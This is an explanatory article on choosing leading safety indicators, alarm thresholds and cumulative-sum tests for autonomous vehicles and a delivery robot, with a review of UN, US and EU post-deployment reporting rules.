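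People will try to improve any number that their manager watches. For example, a company can halve disengagements (when a human takes over control from the software) by improving the software or by telling its operators to intervene less. The second option makes the robot more dangerous. Similarly, requests for remote help fall if the robot becomes more capable, but also if it becomes overconfident and stops sending them.

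Finally, someone has to be responsible for a specific response to the alarm, and "monitor the situation" is not specific enough. A usable rule might be that, within an hour of the alarm, the duty manager stops all crossings of roads with a speed limit above 30 km/h.

The table scores eight signals for the delivery robot, with 2 for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no. The scores are judgements, and the signals would score differently for a robotaxi.

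| Signal | Same cause | Early | Frequent | Robot can measure it | Hard to game | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late approval and slow crossing together | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Stop crossings of fast roads |
| Disengagement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Sort recordings by cause |
| Request for remote help | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Add operators or send out fewer robots |
| Hard braking by the robot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | None that is obvious |
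| Hard braking by nearby cars | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Close that crossing point |
| On-board monitor alarm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Clean the sensors and review a sample |
| Broken traffic rule | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ban the manoeuvre |
| Outside complaint | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Retrieve the recording and call back |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake because it would rank the robot's own hard braking (6 points) above outside complaints (4 points), even though the braking is nearly useless here. A robot that moves at walking pace can stop almost at once, so it brakes hard for dogs and toddlers and has little need to brake for cars. Hard braking by nearby cars is more informative, because a driver who brakes hard for the robot may have narrowly avoided hitting it.

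Complaints score badly as warning signals because they are few and arrive slowly, and their number depends on how easy it is to complain. They are still worth monitoring because a pedestrian can report something that the robot never detected.

A ratio can be more useful than a count. If robots lose their connection 50 times a week and get off the road safely each time, the fallback is working. If they later lose it only 20 times a week but stop in the road in five of those cases, the danger has grown even though the count of lost connections has fallen.

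#### Two recommendations for road vehicles

Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for Britain's Department for Transport, considered 15 leading indicators for self-driving vehicles. They recommend recording four groups straight away:

- how close the vehicle comes to other road users
- its speed, acceleration and sudden changes in acceleration
- the traffic rules it breaks
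- its disengagements, and whether it reached a safe state afterwards.

They would like to add three more once the data are good enough: whether the vehicle detects objects correctly, whether it responds properly, and an overall score for good driving.

They chose these signals partly because they expected them to rise and fall with accidents, although nobody had yet shown this for self-driving vehicles. They also wanted signals that the public can understand and that allow a comparison with human drivers. Disengagements don't allow that comparison, because human drivers have no self-driving system to disengage.

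Schubert and colleagues look for signals inside the vehicle instead. They want safety engineers, system architects and component specialists to agree on the signals early in the design, because a signal may need a sensor or a data connection that is difficult to add later. For the delivery robot, the British list would include the distance to passing cars, and Schubert and colleagues' process might add the age of the camera image. Their paper describes how to organise this work, based on a research project with four prototype vehicles, but doesn't test whether the resulting signals predict accidents.

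The difference comes mainly from who will use the signals. A regulator comparing several companies needs measures that work for any vehicle, as in the British list. A company checking whether an update made its robots worse can compare them with the same robots before the update, so it needs no human benchmark and can also use internal signals.

Perren and colleagues also suggest a way to check a signal after release. In their example, 10% of the events that trigger it are collisions, 60% are near-collisions and 30% are false alarms. They conclude that the signal is seven times as useful as counting collisions alone, because it catches seven times as many risky events.

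The factor of seven overstates the signal's value because it gives near-collisions the same weight as collisions, and a company still needs to find out whether one predicts the other. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, from the same research organisation, lists near-collisions as a lagging measure, alongside collisions. The calculation also starts from events that triggered the signal, so it leaves out collisions that happened without it. A company should also check whether the signal appeared before each collision.

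### Setting the threshold

Suppose the fleet normally has four crossings a week that are both late and slow. Even if nothing changes, some weeks will have two and others seven. If the events are independent, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution, and with an expected number *m* the chance of ten or more is:

P(10 or more) = 1 − Σ<sub>*i*=0…9</sub> e<sup>−*m*</sup> *m*<sup>*i*</sup> / *i*!

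For *m* = 4, the chance of ten or more events in a week is 0.8%, so an alarm set at ten would sound falsely about once in 123 weeks. If an update doubles the danger and *m* rises to 8, the chance is still only 28%, so the alarm would stay silent in nearly three weeks out of four.

| Alarm at | False alarm in a normal week | Alarm in a week at the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 events | 11% | 69% |
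| 8 events | 5% | 55% |
| 10 events | 0.8% | 28% |
| 12 events | 0.1% | 11% |

No threshold in the table does well on both measures, so the choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer only has to spend an afternoon watching recordings, a false alarm every 20 weeks is acceptable, and eight events is a sensible threshold. If every robot has to come off the road, ten or twelve may be better. The company can also use two thresholds, with a review at eight events and a restriction at ten.

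False alarms also add up across signals. With 20 independent signals, each with a 0.8% chance of a false alarm per week, there would be at least one false alarm in 15% of weeks. This is a good reason to set thresholds for a few well-chosen signals and keep the rest for investigations.

The calculation assumes that the number of crossings stays the same each week. If the fleet makes twice as many, the expected number of events rises to eight, and an alarm set at ten would sound in 28% of weeks even if the robots had not changed. The company therefore has to recalculate the expected number of events each week. It should base this on crossings rather than distance, because a robot can travel for kilometres along a pavement without crossing a road.

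The assumption that late and slow crossings occur independently is a bigger problem, because one overloaded phone mast can delay several robots at once. If these crossings always came in pairs, with two pairs a week on average, an alarm at ten crossings would sound falsely in 5% of weeks, more than six times as often as calculated. The company can check whether the count in past weeks varied more than it would under a Poisson distribution. If it did, the company can count each network failure as one event or raise the threshold.

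For some dangers, how long each event lasts matters more than how many events occur. Perren and colleagues recommend recording both where possible. If one robot stops in the road 60 times for one second each and another stops once for a minute, both are stopped for the same total time, but the single long stop is more likely to block an ambulance.

A manufacturer can set thresholds to fit its own vehicle and streets, but then nobody can compare companies. A regulator can set common thresholds instead, but a small difference in operating conditions may change the risk a great deal. One proposal is to start with the manufacturers' thresholds and move to common ones as data accumulate. A manufacturer may choose a threshold it knows it can meet, so the regulator needs to see the evidence behind each one.

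### Adding up evidence over several weeks

The simplest way to catch smaller changes is to count for longer. The expected count over four weeks is 16 events. An alarm set at 27 events would go off falsely in about 0.8% of four-week periods and catch a doubled rate 83% of the time. But the company would check the count only once every four weeks, and an update can do a lot of harm in that time. Perren and colleagues expect 6 to 12 months to be a reasonable period for studying trends, which is far too long to wait when judging a monthly update.

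A cumulative-sum test, which factories have used since the 1950s to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment, looks at the data every week without forgetting the weeks before. It keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + events this week − 6)

The 6 is halfway between the normal four events a week and the eight the company wants to detect. At the normal rate, the total falls by two a week on average until it reaches zero, where it stays. At the doubled rate, it rises by two a week on average. Suppose the alarm sounds when the total reaches 6.

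| Week | Events | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 6, alarm |

No week reached ten events, so the simple threshold would never have triggered a warning. The total cannot fall below zero. If it could, low counts in spring would offset high counts in summer and hide the increase.

If the events are independent, this test gives a false alarm about once in seven years on average, about a third as often as the simple threshold of ten, which gives one every 2.4 years. It detects a doubled rate almost as quickly, after 3.6 weeks on average compared with 3.5. The company could also lower the alarm level to detect the change sooner, and still get fewer false alarms than with the simple threshold.

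Even 3.6 weeks is a long time if the doubled rate means that a robot could be hit at any moment. A larger fleet would shorten this delay more than any formula could. With ten times as many crossings, the company would expect 40 events a week and would notice a doubling to 80 within the first week.

### When one event is enough

Some events are so severe that the company should act on the first one. Suppose the company claims in its safety case that a robot starts to cross without any approval at most once in 100 million crossings, and the fleet has made one million. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing such an event by now was at most about 1%, so a single event is strong evidence against the claim. Waiting for a second event would make the statistics more convincing, but that event might kill someone. Because the robots share their software, it could also happen soon after the first.

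Severity here means the harm an incident could plausibly have caused, even if it caused less. Waymo was therefore right to restrict its cars on the day an empty one drove into floodwater, without waiting for more incidents or an injury.

A company should write the list of such events before release, because once an event has happened it is easy to find a reason why it was special. Waymo, for example, attributed its closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances. Sometimes such a reason will be correct, since a passer-by may have pushed the robot into the road. The first response should therefore be reversible, such as keeping the robots on the pavement until the company knows the cause. Perren and colleagues likewise treat the detailed investigation of single events as a separate task from trend analysis.

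### What the law requires developers to watch

In June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted the newest rules, two parallel texts on automated driving. One of them, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to the regulation. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

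The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, is for a group of countries that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each country is then expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law. A country that cannot do so has to tell the UN why.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on tests with a pass mark, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft technical regulation, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. The draft does require an on-board recorder that stores safety-related data in a form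 investigators can retrieve.

Manufacturers must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A drafting proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* classes collisions as critical. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would count a loss of ability to drive within the approved operating domain as a performance problem that creates an unreasonable risk. Under that proposal, a manufacturer could have to report a car that steered between cones into a closed lane even if it hit nothing, which makes this the most useful part of the rules for early warning. Much will depend on the final guidance, whose draft contains reporting templates and threshold definitions.

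The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected to the thresholds in the draft. It argued that "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing because of minor damage to a sensor. It asked for thresholds like those in the existing American reporting order. The point about bandages is fair, but the one about towing is odd because the American order also requires a report when a self-driving car has to be towed after a crash.

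That order applies to companies that NHTSA has named, and there were 106 of them in May 2026. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out what they must report about self-driving vehicles.

| Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle is towed, or the crash involves a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days after the company hears of it |
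| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or the self-driving vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |

NHTSA expects about 5,400 such reports a year. The order mostly collects lagging indicators, although NHTSA calls it an "early-warning mechanism". A crash is reportable only if it involves a physical impact, so none of the 33 school-bus violations in Austin and Atlanta would have qualified. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, but it also uses complaints and news reports. The order doesn't collect mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. NHTSA says it can ask for the mileage when it investigates.

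A pavement delivery robot probably falls outside these rules. The UN regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, going by the categories listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and the American order covers motor vehicles. The robot's developer would have to choose its warning signals with little guidance from vehicle law.

Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the European Union's AI Act will require providers of these systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Providers will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle law.

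American rules for medical devices, including those that use AI, go further than the crash order in one respect. A manufacturer must report within 30 days any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it harmed nobody the first time. A similar rule for robotaxis would at least have forced Waymo to consider, after the first school bus violation, whether another was likely to injure a child.
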